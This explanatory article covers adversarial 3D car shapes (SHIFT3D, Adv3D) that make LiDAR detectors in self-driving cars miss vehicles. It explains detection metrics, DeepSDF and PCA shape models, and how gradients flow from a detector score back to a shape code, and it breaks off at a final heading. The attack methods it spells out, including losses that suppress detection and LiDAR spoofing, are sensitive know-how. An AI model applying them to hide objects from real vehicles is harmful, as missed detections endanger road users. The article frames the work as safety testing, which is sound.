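# Adversarial 3D shapes found in learned shape spaces, and how they affect object detectors

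## Detectors, adversarial examples and the role of shape

An adversarial 3D shape is the geometry of an object, usually a car, that a search has selected because an object detector handles it badly. The detector misses the object or gives it a very low score, though a person would still recognize it. This can happen even when the object has no stickers or strange paint and the sensor is working perfectly. The two main systems for finding such shapes are SHIFT3D, from the self-driving company Cruise, and Adv3D, from Waabi, another self-driving company. Both date from 2023.

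A missed car matters because the vehicle's planning and control depend on what the detector reports. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) surveys 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. It describes a pipeline in which perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings, planning chooses a path through them, and control steers and brakes. Each stage takes the output of the one before it as correct, so if perception misses a car and no other sensor picks it up, the planner does not avoid it.

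### What a detector takes in and returns

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define a detector's output as a set of triples, each containing a box, a class such as "vehicle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A box in an image needs four numbers for its position and size. A 3D box around an object in a street needs seven: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading angle.

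Many detectors propose far more boxes than there are objects, with several on the same car. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box and discards those that overlap it heavily. To hide a car, an attack therefore has to lower the scores of all the boxes that cover it, or the next-highest-scoring one will be kept instead. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, which attach a single label to a whole image.

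A detector's input depends on the sensor. A LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them, which produces a point cloud, a set of separate 3D positions. Some detectors work on these points directly. Others first group them into small cubes or vertical columns, so that the network has a regular grid to process. PointPillars, one of the detectors attacked with SHIFT3D, uses columns. A camera produces coloured pixels, from which a camera-based detector has to infer depth. Fusion detectors use both point clouds and camera images.

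### Hits, misses and scores

To decide whether a predicted box has found a real car, an evaluator usually computes the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted box A and the true box B:

IoU = volume(A ∩ B) / volume(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the volume they cover together, and it runs from 0 to 1. In driving, evaluators often use areas seen from above instead of volumes. If a car is 4 m long and 2 m wide, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 1 m too far forward, the boxes share 6 m² and together cover 10 m², so the IoU is 0.6. Gammelli and colleagues give 0.5 and 0.7 as the typical cut-offs for a match, so this box would pass at 0.5 but fail at 0.7. The nuScenes driving dataset, as *CoreNet* (2025) describes it, matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of their overlap.

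Once boxes have been matched to objects, recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its boxes that correspond to a real object. Both depend on the score threshold below which the system discards boxes. *SHIFT3D* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows a coupe that a LiDAR detector scores at 0.60 and an adversarial version of it that scores 0.11. If the vehicle acts only on boxes above 0.5, it detects the ordinary coupe and misses the reshaped one, even though the detector proposed a box for it. A threshold of 0.1 would keep that box, but it would also keep every false box that scores above 0.1, and false detections can make a vehicle brake hard (*ADV3D*, 2023).

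Average precision (AP) does not require choosing a score threshold. The evaluator ranks all predicted boxes by score, works down the list, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) calls AP the most common metric for 3D detection.

Chen and colleagues needed something simpler, because they insert one object into each scene and care only whether the detector finds that object. They count it as found if some box above the threshold has its centre within 5 m of the object's centre. Sweeping the threshold from 0 to 1 and plotting recall at each value gives a threshold-recall curve, and the area under it is the threshold-recall AUC. The number has a plain reading. An object whose best box scores 0.60 is found at every threshold below 0.60 and at none above, so it adds exactly 0.60 to the total. The AUC is therefore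 the average best score over all the inserted objects, with a zero for any that got no box. Here are the five pairs of scores that Chen and colleagues print as illustrations:

| Vehicle | Ordinary shape | Adversarial shape |
|---|---|---|
| Sports car | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| SUV | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Convertible | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Beach wagon | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Coupe | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Average (the AUC for these five) | 0.61 | 0.08 |

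At a threshold of 0.45, recall drops from four in five to zero. These are hand-picked examples, and the average drop across all the scenes is much smaller.

The 5 m rule is lenient. A box that belongs to a neighbouring parked car could count as detecting the inserted one, so the measure probably understates the misses, if it errs at all. AP depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in a dataset would leave AP unchanged but halve the threshold-recall AUC. Because the Adv3D experiments report AP and the SHIFT3D experiments mostly report AUC, a ten-point drop in one can't be compared directly with a ten-point drop in the other.

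### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to change a model's output while staying close to the original. NIST traces the idea to attacks on spam filters in 2004 and to theoretical work from 1988. Szegedy and colleagues later coined the name and showed that deep image classifiers were easy to fool. In 2013, they and Biggio and colleagues independently found the method that most later work builds on. The attacker writes the goal as a function of the input, computes its gradient (the direction in which a small change to the input moves the function fastest), and takes steps in that direction. In the classic image case, the total change is too small for a person to notice.

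Work on adversarial shapes uses the same method but does not require the change to be small. Chen and colleagues want it to be visible, because an engineer can learn little from a change that nobody can see, and they call their alterations "naturalistic" to mark the difference. An imperceptible change to a picture of a car leaves the correct label as "car", but a visible change to the shape might not. Researchers therefore have to show that the new shape is still a plausible car, since a detector that ignores a shapeless lump may not be making a mistake.

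Attacks also differ in what the searcher knows. In the white-box setting, the searcher has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, as in SHIFT3D. In the black-box setting, the searcher can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be full confidence scores or just final labels. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. That takes little compute when each query is one image, but in Adv3D each query means simulating a 20-second drive, so the number of queries is a real concern.

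An attacker can also build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it still works on the real target. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, take gradients from a substitute detector but accept a step only if it also worsens the target detector's performance.

Waabi's Adv3D uses a black-box search so that it can work on any driving system, including systems with parts that gradients can't pass through. An engineer with access to all of a system's weights might choose a black-box search for the same reason, so using one doesn't imply a lack of access.

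Attacks can also be digital or physical. A digital attack edits the data inside the computer, while a physical attack changes something in the world that a sensor then records, so its effect has to survive different distances, viewing angles and lighting. NIST's examples include printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. Cheng and colleagues object that many digital attacks on point clouds, which add, delete or shift points, don't correspond to anything that could be built.

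Adversarial shapes are hard to place on either side of this line. A factory could in principle produce an adversarial car body, but SHIFT3D and Adv3D tested their shapes in software, by inserting them into recorded or simulated scans. Cheng and colleagues 3D-printed an adversarial object, put it on the roof of a small car and observed the effect with a real LiDAR. But the object was a deformed sphere and the physical test was small, so it does not settle whether a whole reshaped car would behave on the road as it does in simulation.

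### Four places to intervene

Cheng and colleagues write the path from object to detection compactly. Let P be the point cloud of a scene, M the object's surface as a mesh (corner points joined into small flat faces), and t its position and orientation. A function G works out what the LiDAR would have recorded with the object present, and the detector f turns that into boxes and scores:

boxes and scores = f(G(P, M, t))

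For a camera, G would be image formation, and it would also need the surface colour as input. A person can interfere with this chain at four places without changing the detector.

The earliest thing an attacker can change is the object's shape, M. The sensor then records genuine measurements of a real surface. Shape can cause both missed and false detections. For example, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, describes 3D-printed polyhedra that LiDAR detectors mistook for vehicles.

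An attacker can also change an object's surface colour by adding a sticker, patch or printed texture, without changing its geometry. NIST gives the example of a road sign with black and white stickers. The same survey of vehicle vision mentions attack textures that Oh and Yang tested on a scale model of a car.

An attacker can also alter the sensor's points without changing the object. In LiDAR spoofing, a laser aimed at the sensor creates returns from nonexistent objects or suppresses returns from real ones. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark built around such attacks, covers both injection and removal of points. Cheng and colleagues doubt that spoofing works as well outdoors as in the laboratory, because weather and sensor noise interfere and the results are hard to reproduce.

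The remaining target is the image pixels. Editing them one by one requires access to the data between camera and detector, which an attacker at the roadside probably doesn't have. GhostStripe, another attack in the vehicle-vision survey, avoids this requirement by using flickering LEDs. Because many cameras read out an image row by row, the flicker produces stripes across the picture.

### Why a LiDAR records mostly shape

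A laser beam that leaves the sensor at position s in direction e returns a point at s + k·e, where k is the distance to the first surface it hits. The sensor sets the direction, so only k depends on the surroundings. A parked car therefore affects the point cloud by stopping certain beams at certain distances, and for a given position, the car's shape determines which beams and what distances. *ADV3D* accordingly calls the shape of other road users "the primary factor for LiDAR point clouds".

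Shape is the primary information LiDAR provides, but many LiDARs also record the strength of each return, which varies with the surface material. The detectors in the SHIFT3D experiments did not use return strength, so repainting a car would not have changed their input. The simulation also assumes that no points go missing because of the material, which may not hold for a very dark or mirror-like car.

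In a camera image, by contrast, the brightness of a pixel depends on the surface's colour, its angle and the light that falls on it, and one image cannot show how much each contributed. Depth must be inferred, and *SARFusion* (2026), a paper on combining the two sensors, notes that the inference is weakest for distant, partly hidden or weakly textured objects. If a camera-based detector misses a reshaped car, the cause might be the new outline, the new shading, or the way the paint now stretches over the body. A miss by a LiDAR-based detector has far fewer possible causes, which is a good reason to study shape with LiDAR first.

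### Searching a short code

The direct way to find a car shape that a given detector will miss is to move the vertices of a car mesh. A detailed mesh has thousands of vertices, and nearly every combination of moves produces a crumpled surface that no manufacturer would build. The search therefore needs penalties for roughness and limits on size, and even these may not be enough. The alternative is to train a model on a collection of vehicle designs until it can produce a whole surface from a short list of numbers, called the latent code. The search then changes the code instead of the vertices, and any code within a reasonable range produces some kind of car. In SHIFT3D, the code has 256 numbers.

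The small number of variables can be at most part of the explanation, because the sphere that Cheng and colleagues deform has 162 vertices, and so 486 coordinates, less than twice the length of a SHIFT3D code. What the variables control also matters, since random changes to the 486 coordinates give a dented ball, while a modest random change to a latent code gives a slightly different car. However, the search can find only the failures that its shape model can express. If the training collection held no car with a mattress strapped to the roof, the search is unlikely to produce one, however badly the detector would perform on it.

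The word "adversarial" can mislead, because a safety tester can use the same procedure as an attacker. An attacker would have to turn the code into a physical vehicle and put it in front of the right self-driving car, which would be expensive. A tester can stop at the simulation, provided the shape could plausibly turn up in traffic. Chen and colleagues present their work as a way to find failures before a system is on the road, and NIST gives testing against the worst case as the main reason to study white-box attacks. An attacker needs only one shape that works reliably, whereas a tester wants many different ones and wants to know what they have in common.

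## How a learned model turns a short code into a surface

SHIFT3D gets from a latent code to a car with a neural network, and Adv3D does it with a linear formula. Both describe the car's surface with a signed distance function (SDF). An SDF takes a point in space and returns its distance to the nearest part of the surface, with a minus sign if the point lies inside the object. For a sphere of radius r centred on the origin, the function is

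g(x) = |x| − r

where |x| is the distance from the centre to the point x. If r is 1 m, a point 3 m from the centre has the value 2, the centre itself has the value −1, and every point on the sphere has the value 0. The surface is the set of points where g equals zero, so the formula describes it completely without listing any vertices.

A car's SDF has no such simple formula, but it works the same way. The surface has to be closed, because otherwise "inside" would have no meaning. *Uncertainty modeling for fine-tuned implicit functions* (Susmelj, Macuglia and colleagues, 2024) describes the main alternative, an occupancy function, which returns 1 inside the object and 0 outside. An SDF also gives the distance to the surface, and at the surface its value rises fastest in the direction the surface faces.

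One function can describe many shapes if it takes a code for the shape as an input. For example, g(z, x) = |x| − z is zero on the sphere of radius z centered at the origin, so each positive number z gives a different sphere. This is an implicit shape model whose latent code is a single number. For cars, a trained network replaces the formula and the code is longer, but the surface for a code z is still the set of points x where g(z, x) = 0.

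### How DeepSDF learns its codes

The network in SHIFT3D follows a design that Park, Florence and colleagues (2019) introduced in *DeepSDF*. They used ShapeNet, a large public collection of 3D models, to train a separate network for each class of object. They scaled each mesh to fit inside a sphere of radius 1, sampled about 500,000 points, mostly near its surface, and recorded the signed distance at each.

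Computing the sign takes care because human-designed meshes often have gaps and leftover internal parts. Park and colleagues therefore placed 100 virtual cameras around each object and kept only the outer shell that the cameras could see. They discarded any mesh with more than 2% of its triangles visible from both sides.

The network takes the 256 numbers of the code and the three coordinates of a point. It passes these 259 numbers through eight layers and returns one number, an estimate of the signed distance at that point. Each evaluation covers only one point, so drawing the car's whole surface takes a great many evaluations.

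Training reduces the gap between the network's estimate f(z, x) and the true distance s, after limiting both to a narrow range:

loss = |clamp(f(z, x), δ) − clamp(s, δ)|

Here clamp(s, δ) leaves s unchanged if it is between −δ and δ, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. Park and colleagues set δ to 0.01, which is about 2.5 cm for a car 4.5 m long. If a point's true distance is 0.30 and the network returns 0.20, both are clamped to 0.01 and the loss is zero. If the true distance is 0.004 and the network returns −0.003, the loss is 0.007, even though this estimate is much closer. This concentrates the network's capacity near the surface, since farther away it only has to predict which side of the surface a point is on, not its exact distance.

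Many shape models, including the point-cloud autoencoders behind some other attacks, also train an encoder, a second network that reads an object and computes its code. Park and colleagues leave the encoder out. They give every training object its own code, filled at first with small random numbers, and treat the codes as unknowns alongside the network's weights. At each step, the gradient of the loss adjusts the weights, which all the objects share, and also the code of each object in the batch. The complete quantity that training minimises, with i running over objects and j over sample points, is

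Σᵢ [ Σⱼ loss(f(zᵢ, xⱼ), sⱼ) + |zᵢ|² / σ² ]

The last term penalizes long codes. With σ at 0.01, it multiplies the squared length of each code by 10,000, which pulls all the codes towards zero and so towards one another. Park and colleagues say they needed this term to get a compact set of shapes and to help training converge.

### Fitting a code to a new object

Without an encoder, the only way to find the code of an unfamiliar car is to search for it. The weights now stay fixed, and the search looks for the code that best explains the points measured on the new object:

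ẑ = the z that minimises Σⱼ loss(f(z, xⱼ), sⱼ) + |z|² / σ²

This takes about 10 seconds per object in Park and colleagues' comparison, against a third of a second or less for the other methods they timed. But it can work from only a few points, and these can all come from one side of the object, as in a depth image. The model then fills in the hidden side from what it learned in training. Susmelj and colleagues, who reconstruct spines from medical scans, warn that anything a model fills in this way needs caution, however good it looks.

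On ShapeNet cars, DeepSDF's average surface error was about half that of two earlier methods, one based on a grid of small cubes and one that bends flat sheets into shape. These cars were in the training set, so the test measures how well a 256-number code can store a known car. The results Park and colleagues report for unseen objects cover chairs, planes, tables, lamps and sofas. DeepSDF did well on most of these too, but the researchers also show some failed reconstructions, which they attribute to too little training data or a search that did not converge.

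For SHIFT3D, Chen and colleagues kept DeepSDF's original architecture and training procedure and trained on ShapeNet's "Automobile" category. Their searches start from five ordinary cars reconstructed by DeepSDF, so any detail the network smoothed away was missing before the attack began. They also had to set each car's size by hand, because scaling every training mesh to the same sphere discards its original size.

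### The linear model in Adv3D

*Adv3D* builds its shape model from computer-aided design (CAD) models of sedans, sports cars, SUVs, vans and pickup trucks, without a neural network. It shrinks each vehicle to fit in a unit cube, lays a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 points over the cube, and computes the signed distance at each point, cut off beyond a certain distance. Each vehicle becomes a list of 1,000,000 numbers, written Φ.

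Neighbouring values in such a list are nearly equal, and all cars have much in common, so the lists differ from one another in far fewer than a million independent ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns of change that account for most of the differences. It starts from the average list μ, finds the direction in which the vehicles vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The team kept three of these directions, called components, as the columns of a matrix W. Two formulas then convert between grids and codes:

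z = Wᵀ(Φ − μ)

Φ̂ = Wz + μ

The first measures how far a vehicle lies from the average along each of the three components, and the second rebuilds a grid from those three numbers. The rebuilt grid Φ̂ matches Φ only as closely as three components can describe the vehicle.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the grid has four points, two on a vertical line through the bonnet, at heights of 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and two on a vertical line through the roof, at 1 m and 2 m. To keep things simple, let the value at each point be its height minus the height of the car's surface on that line. The average car has its bonnet at 1 m and its roof at 1.5 m, and there are two components:

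μ = (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5)

w₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½), which lowers the whole car

w₂ = (½, ½, −½, −½), which lowers the bonnet and raises the roof

Now take a car with a bonnet at 0.9 m and a roof at 1.8 m:

Φ = (−0.4, 0.6, −0.8, 0.2)

Φ − μ = (0.1, 0.1, −0.3, −0.3)

z₁ = ½(0.1 + 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.3) = −0.2

z₂ = ½(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.4

To decode the shape, we compute −0.2w₁ + 0.4w₂ + μ, which gives exactly the Φ we started with. On the bonnet line, the value rises from −0.4 at 0.5 m to 0.6 at 1.5 m, so it crosses zero at 0.9 m, the height of the bonnet. If we had kept only the first component, the code would be −0.2, and the rebuilt car would have its bonnet at 1.1 m and its roof at 1.6 m. This is the average car made 10 cm taller, without the low bonnet and high cabin that distinguished the original.

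In three dimensions, an algorithm called marching cubes finds these zero crossings. It goes through the grid one cube at a time, with a grid point at each of the cube's eight corners. If the values at the two ends of an edge have opposite signs, the surface must cross that edge, and the algorithm places a vertex at the crossing, using the same interpolation as in the toy case. It then joins the vertices into a mesh of triangles. Park and colleagues also used marching cubes when they measured DeepSDF's accuracy, on a much finer grid with 512 points per side.

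The search in Adv3D adjusts five numbers. Three are the PCA code, and the other two stretch or shrink the finished car's width and length by factors between 0.8 and 1.3. Keeping more components would capture finer detail, but the team found the blended shapes then looked less realistic. They reason that the leading components hold properties all vehicles share, while the later ones mostly hold the peculiarities of individual vehicles.

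Even with three components, some of the shapes have artifacts or oblong wheels. The construction offers two likely reasons for the wheels. The simpler one is the length factor, since stretching a car by 1.3 makes each wheel 30% longer than it is high. The other is that every grid the model can produce is a weighted blend of the training grids, and blending two SDFs does not blend the objects in the way a person would. Take two cars whose front wheels have a radius of 0.35 m, with one wheel 0.4 m further forward than the other. A designer asked for the car in between would draw a round wheel in the middle. Averaging the two wheels' distance functions gives

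½(|x − a| − r) + ½(|x + a| − r) = 0, or |x − a| + |x + a| = 2r

where a and −a are the two wheel centres, measured from the midpoint between them. That is the equation of an ellipse, here 0.70 m long and only about 0.57 m high.

### What each shape space can reach

SHIFT3D and Adv3D both drew on *SAMP* (Engelmann, Stückler and Leibe, 2017) for reducing a car to a few numbers. *SAMP* used learned knowledge of vehicle shapes and motion to reconstruct moving cars. However, SHIFT3D and Adv3D search very different spaces.

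| | DeepSDF in SHIFT3D | PCA model in Adv3D |
|---|---|---|
| Training objects | ShapeNet "Automobile" models | CAD sedans, sports cars, SUVs, vans and pickups |
| From code to surface | A neural network estimates the distance at any point | A weighted sum of grids, then marching cubes |
| Numbers to search | 256 | 5 |
| What limits detail | Network capacity and the number of training samples | Three components and the grid spacing |
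| Vehicle size | Set by hand | Width and length factors are part of the search |
| Simplest limit on the code | Distance from the starting code | Lowest and highest training value of each component |

Adv3D's space has five variables, few enough to search using only the driving system's outputs. As a comparison, Adv3D tried three settings for each variable, which took 3⁵ = 243 shapes. SHIFT3D's space has 256 variables, so three settings for each would give about 10¹²² shapes. Without gradients to show which way to move, a search would be very unlikely to cover that space.

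A code of only a few numbers is also easy to bound. *ADV3D* recorded the lowest and highest value of each PCA number over the CAD models and kept the search between them. The same rule would achieve far less with 256 numbers, because almost all the combinations within those ranges would be far from any training car. Even with a few numbers the rule is imperfect, because it allows a shape to combine the highest values of two numbers when those values may come from very different vehicles.

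A small shape space leaves out most of what makes one car different from another. If the longest vehicle in Adv3D's collection were 6 m long, the grid points would be about 6.6 cm apart, so anything much thinner, such as an aerial, could disappear. Keeping only three components loses much more detail than the grid does. A spoiler or roof rack that appears on only a few vehicles hardly affects the main directions of variation, so the search can't add one to a sedan.

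DeepSDF can represent more of such details, but only if the training cars had them and the network retained them. Its code cannot change the car's overall size, which limits its use for testing detectors because a shorter car reflects fewer laser beams. Later work replaces both models with text-to-3D generators, which can produce a much wider range of objects.

### Why nearby codes usually give similar cars

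A search that moves through a shape space in small steps needs each step to change the car only slightly. This holds in the linear model because the columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so moving the code by a distance d moves the grid of distances by exactly d. With a million grid points, the typical change at each point is d/1000. A small step can still make a thin part appear or vanish where the value crosses zero, but it cannot abruptly change the whole car.

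DeepSDF has no such exact rule. Its output changes continuously with the code, but a small change in the code can still change the output a lot. In practice, the training procedure encourages similar cars to have similar codes. Park and colleagues found it important to start all the codes very small so that the codes of similar shapes would not drift apart, and the penalty on long codes keeps them close together afterwards. When they moved in a straight line from one object's code to another's, the shapes along the way looked like sensible objects. The paper shows this with a few pictures, so it is not clear how often it fails.

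Leaving out the encoder does not seem to make the space of codes less smooth or harder to search. Park and colleagues compared their DeepSDF method with a standard autoencoder on handwritten digits, using codes of 2 to 15 numbers. Large parts of the autoencoder's code space produced images that did not look like digits, and searching it for the code of a given digit failed badly. DeepSDF gave a smoother space in which the search worked. Digits are much simpler than cars, but the result is relevant because an adversarial attack also has to search a space of codes.

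*Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (2022) gives an example of a network that is not smooth enough. Its authors trained a standard network to produce a ring at code 0 and a double ring at code 1. The network failed to produce a smooth change between them. The remedy was to penalise the network's Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

|f(z, x) − f(z′, x)| ≤ L |z − z′|

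for any two codes z and z′. A small L means that a small step in the code can't change the distance at any point by much. The example is a hard one, with only two training shapes and a hole to open between them, and a network trained on a large collection of cars has far less empty space to bridge. It does show that smoothness depends on how the network was trained.

Even in a perfectly smooth space, some codes may not decode to a car, because training checks the network's output only at the codes of the training objects. In the toy model, the code (0, 2) gives the values (0.5, 1.5, −1.5, −0.5). Both values on the bonnet line are positive, so there is no bonnet, and both on the roof line are negative, so the car extends out of the top of the grid. Small, smooth steps lead from the average car to this malformed shape.

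Researchers who fit DeepSDF codes to real LiDAR scans run into the same problem. *Mending Neural Implicit Modeling for 3D Vehicle Reconstruction in the Wild* (2021) reports that during the search, the model bends the surface to match noise in the scan, so the code can leave the region of realistic shapes and produce artifacts. The result also depends on the starting code. Chen and colleagues often got unrealistic cars when they searched all 256 dimensions to reconstruct real vehicles from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of driving scans, so they ran PCA on the training codes and searched only the 10 main directions.

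An adversarial search is probably more prone to this problem than a reconstruction. Measured points from a real car constrain a reconstruction, whereas an attack is optimized for a low score, which a broken car may well get. Chen and colleagues nevertheless let the attack itself use all 256 dimensions and relied on a penalty to keep the code near that of the starting car.

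## Following the detector's score back to the shape code

SHIFT3D requires the slope of the detector's score for each of the 256 numbers in the shape code, meaning how much the score changes when that number changes slightly. Testing the numbers one at a time would mean rebuilding the scene and running the detector 256 extra times before every step of the search, or about 10,000 times in a search of 40 steps. Chen and colleagues instead calculate all 256 slopes together by working backwards from the score to the LiDAR points, then to the car's surface, and then to the code.

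### Putting a car into a recorded scan

The search starts with a real scan from the Waymo Open Dataset, into which the program inserts the car 15 to 50 m from the sensor. The scan lists only the points where beams ended, but a straight line from the sensor to each point recovers the beam. For a sensor at position s and a recorded point x̂, the beam's length and direction are

k̂ = |x̂ − s|

e = (x̂ − s) / k̂

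Most beams pass far from the inserted car, so the program skips any beam that stays outside a sphere of radius 7 m around the car. It places sample points no more than 0.1 m apart along each remaining beam. DeepSDF describes the car in the car's own coordinates, so the program shifts and rotates each point into those coordinates before evaluating the SDF, g.

If g is positive at every sample, the beam misses the car and its point stays where it was. If g is negative at any sample, the car would have blocked the beam. The program then runs a binary search between the first negative sample and the one just before it. It evaluates g halfway, keeps the half whose ends have opposite signs, and repeats this 30 times, which narrows a 10 cm gap to about a tenth of a nanometre.

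Suppose a beam originally hit a wall 30 m away, and the inserted car's door now blocks it at 19.94 m. Because g is positive at 19.9 m and negative at 20 m, the binary search finds the crossing between them. The program then moves the recorded point from the wall to the door. Doing this for every blocked beam gives the car its points and leaves the shadow a real car would cast on the wall.

Sampling at fixed steps needs only the sign of g, so the clamping in DeepSDF's training does no harm here. But thin parts can fall between two samples. If a beam crosses 5 cm of a wing mirror, there is only about a one in two chance that a sample lands inside it.

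The method also can't rebuild beams that left no point in the original scan. If a beam went into the open sky, any part of the car that would have stopped it gets no point either. This could matter even for an ordinary roof. If the sensor is 2 m above flat ground and a roof 30 m away is 1.5 m high, the beam that just clears the roof reaches the ground 120 m from the sensor, which may be too far away to have left a point. The ordinary and adversarial cars both lose points this way, so the missing points should affect the comparison between them less than they affect either score.

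Chen and colleagues keep the car at least 15 m away partly because a closer car would catch more beams than their computer's memory could handle.

### What the search tries to lower

The detector then processes the altered scan and proposes boxes yᵢ with scores pᵢ. If y\* is the true box of the inserted car, the adversarial loss is

L = Σᵢ −IoU(y\*, yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)

For example, two boxes on the car might have IoUs of 0.8 and 0.5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.6, respectively. They add 1.84 and 0.46 to the loss. If the search lowers the first score to 0.1, that box adds only 0.08, and most of the remaining loss comes from the second box. The search then lowers the second score as well, which is necessary because of non-maximum suppression. A box on another car has an IoU of zero with y\* and adds nothing to the loss, so hiding other cars would not reduce it.

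The logarithm also affects how strongly the loss pushes down each box's score. Most detectors compute p by applying a sigmoid function to an unbounded number a, so the slope of −log(1 − p) with respect to a is p. Before weighting by IoU, a box with a score of 0.95 gets 95% of the maximum push, and a box with a score of 0.05 gets 5%. Low-scoring boxes, which the vehicle would discard anyway, therefore have little influence on the search.

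Both the IoU and the score can change with the car's shape, but Chen and colleagues pass gradients only through the score so that the search will reduce the detector's confidence rather than alter the boxes. If gradients also passed through the IoU, the search could lower the loss by shifting a confident box to one side of the car, and that box would still alert a planner to an object. The full loss also includes a penalty for moving the code too far from its starting value.

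### How a beam's length depends on the code

Running the detector backwards gives a vector dL/dxᵢ for each LiDAR point, which tells how the loss would change if the point moved slightly in any direction. But a change in the car's shape alters only the distance kᵢ in xᵢ = s + kᵢeᵢ, so what counts is eᵢ · dL/dxᵢ, the change in loss for each metre that the beam gets longer. By the chain rule,

dL/dz = Σᵢ mᵢ (eᵢ · dL/dxᵢ) dkᵢ/dz

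where mᵢ is 1 for a point on the inserted car and 0 for a point in the background.

The remaining factor, dkᵢ/dz, is harder to compute because the program found kᵢ by binary search, a series of yes-or-no decisions about which half of the range to keep. A tiny change in the shape code normally leaves all those decisions the same, so differentiating the search step by step would give a slope of zero, even though the surface has moved.

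The solution is to forget how the program found k and use a fact about the result. The point lies on the surface, so

g(z, s + ke) = 0

Now change the code by a small amount δz and let the beam's length change by δk, so that the new point lies on the new surface. The value of g was zero before and is zero afterwards, so its total change is zero. That change has two parts, one from the code and one from the point's movement along the beam:

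(∂g/∂z) · δz + (e · ∇ₓg) δk = 0

Here ∂g/∂z is the effect of the code on g at a fixed point in space, and ∇ₓg is the gradient of g with respect to position. The product e · ∇ₓg is the rate at which g changes as the point moves along the beam. Dividing by it gives the formula that SHIFT3D uses:

dk/dz = −(e · ∇ₓg)⁻¹ ∂g/∂z

This technique is called implicit differentiation. Before SHIFT3D, Niemeyer, Mescheder and colleagues (2019) derived the same expression for the depth of a surface seen by a camera in *Differentiable Volumetric Rendering*. They point out that it needs only the value at the surface, so the computer doesn't have to store anything about the other samples on the ray. On a 30 m LiDAR beam, that means about 300 fewer samples to store.

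The formula also doesn't need g to be an accurate distance. If a network's values near the surface were all double the true distances, both factors would double and the doubling would cancel out. Niemeyer and colleagues used an occupancy function, which contains no distances.

In practice, Chen and colleagues compute the gradient in three backward passes:

1. They run the detector backwards to get dL/dxᵢ for every point, and multiply it by the beam direction to get eᵢ · dL/dxᵢ.
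2. They run the SDF network backwards to get ∇ₓg at every point on the car, and from it (eᵢ · ∇ₓg)⁻¹.
3. They treat the results as fixed weights, add up the SDF values at the surface points with those weights, and run the SDF network backwards from this sum to the code.

The weighted sum is zero because g is zero at every surface point, but its gradient with respect to z is the one needed.

### The same calculation on a sphere

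The sphere from the earlier example has the SDF g(r, x) = |x| − r, and its code is its radius r. Increasing r lowers g by the same amount everywhere, so ∂g/∂r = −1. The gradient ∇ₓg has length 1 and points straight outwards. Here r = 1 m, and the beams travel along the x axis, so e = (1, 0, 0).

The central beam hits the sphere at (−1, 0, 0), where the outward direction is (−1, 0, 0). This gives e · ∇ₓg = −1 and

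dk/dr = −(−1)⁻¹ × (−1) = −1

If the radius grows by 1 cm, the beam gets 1 cm shorter, as one would expect.

A parallel beam that passes 0.8 m from the centre hits the sphere at (−0.6, 0.8, 0), because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The outward direction there is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), so e · ∇ₓg = −0.6 and

dk/dr = −(−0.6)⁻¹ × (−1) = −1/0.6 ≈ −1.67

Here the surface slants away from the sensor, and the beam has to shorten by more than 1 cm to meet a surface that has moved outwards by 1 cm. The closer a beam is to the rim, the stronger this effect:

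| Distance from centre | e · ∇ₓg | dk/dr | Predicted shortening if r grows by 1 cm | Actual shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −1 | −1 | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 0.8 m | −0.6 | −1.67 | 1.67 cm | 1.65 cm |
| 0.99 m | −0.14 | −7.09 | 7.1 cm | 5.9 cm |
| 1.005 m | no hit | no term | 0 | all the way from the background to the sphere |

The slope grows without limit toward the rim because calculating it involves dividing by e · ∇ₓg, which approaches zero there. If parallel beams cover the sphere evenly, the 1% nearest the rim contribute 10% of the total slope. The slope also predicts the real movement least accurately for these beams.

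LiDAR beams hit large areas of a car at a shallow angle. If the sensor is 2 m above the ground and a flat roof 20 m away is 1.5 m high, the beams fall by only 1 cm for every 40 cm they travel. Lowering the roof by 1 cm therefore moves the points on it back by 40 cm, and lowering it by a few more centimetres makes some beams miss it by passing over its far end. The gradient may depend heavily on a few beams like these, and Chen and colleagues do not mention capping their contribution.

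The last row of the table shows a different problem. The beam at 1.005 m misses the sphere, so its mask m is 0 and it adds nothing to the gradient. But if the radius grows to 1.01 m, the beam hits the sphere and its point jumps there from the background. If the radius instead shrinks by 2 cm, the beam at 0.99 m misses the sphere and its point jumps to whatever is behind, rather than moving back by the 14 cm calculated from its slope.

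The slope at the original radius could not have predicted either jump. The jumps appear only when the program renders the scene again, determines which beams now hit, and resets the masks. Growing the sphere by 1 cm increases its visible area by about 2%, so if 300 beams hit it before, about six more will hit it after. A single step changes only a few beams, but over a whole search many points can appear or disappear even though no gradient accounted for those changes.

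The detector also introduces discontinuities, because in PointPillars the network's input changes abruptly when a point crosses from one column to the next. *RenderBender*, a survey of attacks through differentiable renderers (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), describes an earlier attack, LiDAR-Adv, that smoothed out non-differentiable features of this kind so that gradients could pass. Chen and colleagues differentiate through the unmodified detector.

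### Forty steps, with a new scan after each

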